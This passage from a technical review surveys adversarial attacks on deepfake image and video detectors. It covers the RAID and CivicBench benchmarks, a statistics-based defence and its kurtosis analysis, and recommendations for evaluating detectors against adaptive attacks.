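| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, computed on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training on all three attacks cut errors from 85.7% to 1.1% on familiar data but raised them from 53.0% to 59.1% on the new dataset. Varying the substitute model during training reduced errors on FaceForensics++ from 20.1% to 6.2% under perturbations from other model designs, but it did not solve the problem on Celeb-DF v2. The suggested explanation is that the detectors overfit to the attacked images in their training set.

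Testing only clean images from the new dataset would have missed this. On unattacked Celeb-DF v2 images, average AUROC was 0.798 without adversarial training and between 0.817 and 0.829 with it, so adversarial training would have appeared to help.

Even the low error rates on familiar data are probably optimistic. The benchmark calls the same-design case "white box", but all its test perturbations were computed against detectors without adversarial training rather than the defended versions. The 1.1% error rate therefore applies to attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

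### RAID: one set of attacked images for every detector

*RAID* lets researchers test a detector against perturbations from other models with little compute. The benchmark starts from 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 fakes from four text-to-image models. PGD perturbs each of the 24,000 images at limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, which gives the main set of 72,000 attacked images. A revised version adds two sets of the same size, made with other attacks.

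Each perturbation raises the average loss of seven detectors, three based on CLIP and four on convolutional networks:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7}L_m(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Averaging across detectors matters because a perturbation computed on a single detector always left at least one of the other six almost unaffected. When the attack was computed on six detectors and tested on the seventh, the seventh's AUROC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36 at 16/255. As a control, random noise within the same limits lowered AUROC by 10% to 16% of its clean value, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%.

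In the main result, all nine detectors that had no part in making the attacked images became less accurate at ranking real and fake images at every limit. At 16/255, DDA's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and OmniAID's from 0.78 to 0.15. D³, AIDE and Effort lost less, ending at 0.67, 0.60 and 0.56. Four linear classifiers on other encoders fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75.

Failing this test is strong evidence that a detector isn't robust, but *RAID* warns that passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. The images are fixed, so their perturbations aren't adapted to removal maps designed later. The perturbations also weren't designed to survive processing. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the relative loss of AUROC on the three CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%. A defence that recompresses its input could therefore do well on RAID and still fail against an attacker who plans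 for compression.

### Hiding fakes and framing real footage

An attacker can also make real footage look fake, which most tests don't cover. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) attacked video detectors both ways, making fake clips look real and real clips look fake. Their benchmark has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, from eight video generators, and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The detectors had been trained on a different dataset, and the attacker had full knowledge of each one.

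The table compares three CLIP-style detectors with Tau-Anchor, the paper's own method. The first is Ojha and colleagues' linear layer. The other two are linear layers on encoders hardened against attack: the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and Δ-CLIP, which was pretrained on attacked images throughout. Tau-Anchor fine-tunes the last four blocks of Δ-CLIP on attacked real and fake clips, and pushes attacked fakes further above the decision threshold. Each threshold flags 5% of the benchmark's unattacked real clips. All figures are percentages.

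| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged, 1/255 | Fakes flagged, 4/255 | Attacked real clips flagged, 1/255 | Attacked real clips flagged, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear layer | 36.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| FARE, linear layer | 39.4 | 33.9 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 62.3 |
| Δ-CLIP, linear layer | 18.2 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9 | 73.1 | 58.5 | 12.4 | 22.2 |

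With the FARE encoder, the detector still flagged more than half of its original share of fakes at 4/255, but it also flagged 62% of the attacked real clips. A test of hidden fakes alone would miss the false alarms and make the detector look fairly robust. Δ-CLIP with a linear layer was the hardest to trick into flagging real clips, largely because it flagged few clips of any kind. Most of Tau-Anchor's robustness probably comes from its encoder, since ordinary adversarial training on the same encoder kept 55.1% of fakes flagged at 4/255, compared with 59.3% for Tau-Anchor on the same smaller set of clips.

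Cakiroglu and colleagues also set these thresholds on the benchmark's own real clips, which gives the detectors an advantage they wouldn't have in use. With the threshold from its training data instead, the Δ-CLIP linear layer flagged 35.1% of unattacked real clips, seven times the intended rate, while Tau-Anchor flagged 6.4%.

Cakiroglu and colleagues explain robustness by comparing two distances. A clip's margin is the distance between its score s(x) and the threshold τ, and the attack's reach is the furthest it can move the score towards the threshold. A flagged fake stays flagged under every allowed perturbation exactly when

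$$s(x)-\tau\;\ge\;\max_{x'}\,\big[s(x)-s(x')\big]$$

where x′ runs over all versions of the clip within the limit. For detectors on Δ-CLIP, the reach grew almost in proportion to the limit. An attack at 1/255 therefore predicted the share of clips that would change label at 4/255 to within 11 percentage points.

A removal map can reduce both the margin and the reach, so it protects an image only if the margin ends up larger than the reach. Suppose a fake has a margin of 6 and the attack has a reach of 9. If a map halves both, the margin is 3 and the reach is 4.5, so the attack still works. If it halves the margin to 3 but cuts the reach to 2, the attack fails. On one of the general video datasets, a linear layer on Δ-CLIP had about the same median margin as one on ordinary CLIP, but the median reach was 132 times smaller.

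### Adding statistics instead of removing a shift

A defender could also leave the shift in place and give the detector other evidence, which the attack hardly changes. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, against an attack by Abdullah and colleagues. That attack adjusts the weights of an image generator until its pictures match a prompt, such as "a smiling face", and fool a substitute detector. It adds no perturbation to the pixels, so there is no perturbation limit ε and no clean copy of each image for a removal method to learn from.

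The added evidence comes from the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of frequencies, each with a coefficient. The method summarises these coefficients by their mean, variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis. For coefficients c with mean μ and standard deviation σ, kurtosis is

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(c-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the mean and a few are far from it. If half the coefficients are +1 and half are −1, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the kurtosis is 1. If 98% are zero and the rest are split equally between +7.07 and −7.07, the mean and variance are the same but the kurtosis is 50. Generators that enlarge an image in stages leave periodic patterns, which appear as spikes at a few frequencies. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that current attacks make the mean and variance look real but do little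 to make the kurtosis look real.

They added such statistics to five older detectors. One that already used cosine coefficients improved the most. The attack reduced its recall by 88.4% without the new statistics and by 9.8% with them.

They also modified D³, the best of seven recent detectors under this attack. The new version compares CLIP's embedding of the image with that of a copy whose patches are shuffled and rotated, and with features of the image's noise. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.15% on one set of attacked images, and from 75–86% to 91–95% on six other sets.

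Kurtosis probably doesn't explain this rise. The modified D³ takes the cosine transform across the three inputs, so each feature has only three coefficients. The kurtosis of any three numbers that aren't all equal is exactly 1.5, so if the code follows the description, the kurtosis carries no information about the image. Yet accuracy was 85.3% with the mean alone, 79.0% with two statistics, 79.6% with three and 97.15% with all four. Some other difference between the training runs may account for the jump. The comparison with the original D³ is also confounded, because the modified version also trained on unattacked images from the collection used for the attack, while the original used its published weights.

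The gain was much smaller against pixel perturbations, the kind that removal methods address. On RAID, average precision rose from 0.857 to 0.873. In a preliminary adaptive attack, Shahjahan and colleagues matched the kurtosis of fakes to that of real images in each frequency band, which reduced the improved cosine detector's recall by about 30%.

Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained the modified detector on video and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. It flagged 23.3% of fakes without an attack, 2.3% under attack at 1/255 and none at 2/255. These figures are a rough guide because the detector was designed for still images and its scores varied with the model of graphics processor. But they fit the adaptive result on images, that attackers who know about an added statistic can optimise against it too.

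### Attacks on the finished defence, and what to report

Many studies still leave out attackers who know the defence. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), for example, limits its robustness claims to transfer attacks, attacks that rebuild the image with a generator, and ordinary image degradation. Stating the limit is good practice, but it leaves the hardest case open. ATAC's collapse under an attack computed through its correction shows how much that case can matter.

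A standard attack suite isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks have to be designed for each defence. An attack on a removal map should at least compute gradients through the map. A gradient-free attack is also a useful check, as it was for CLIPure. If the defender changes the map afterwards, the attacker has to start again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

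Adaptive attacks are slow, so studies often run them on few images and should report how many. If an attack fails on all 40 images in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

A study of a shift-removal method should give these figures:

| Figure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before and after removal | Use the same images and a threshold fixed in advance. Add the retained detection signal, as an AUROC. |
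| Robust accuracy on held-out attacks | Hold out the attack method, generator, dataset and substitute model, first separately and then together. |
| Robust accuracy on adaptive attacks | Attack the final version of the whole system at several limits, and count an image as correct only if it survives every attack. |
| False alarms on real images | Use the same fixed threshold on unattacked real images and on real images attacked to look fake. |
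| How well a fresh classifier reads the attack label S | Report the AUROC of several new classifiers, separately for real and fake images. |

The last measurement should also cover the held-out attacks. If newly trained classifiers reach an AUROC of 0.5 on the training attack but 0.9 on a new one, the map has removed the traces of the training attack but left those of the new one detectable.
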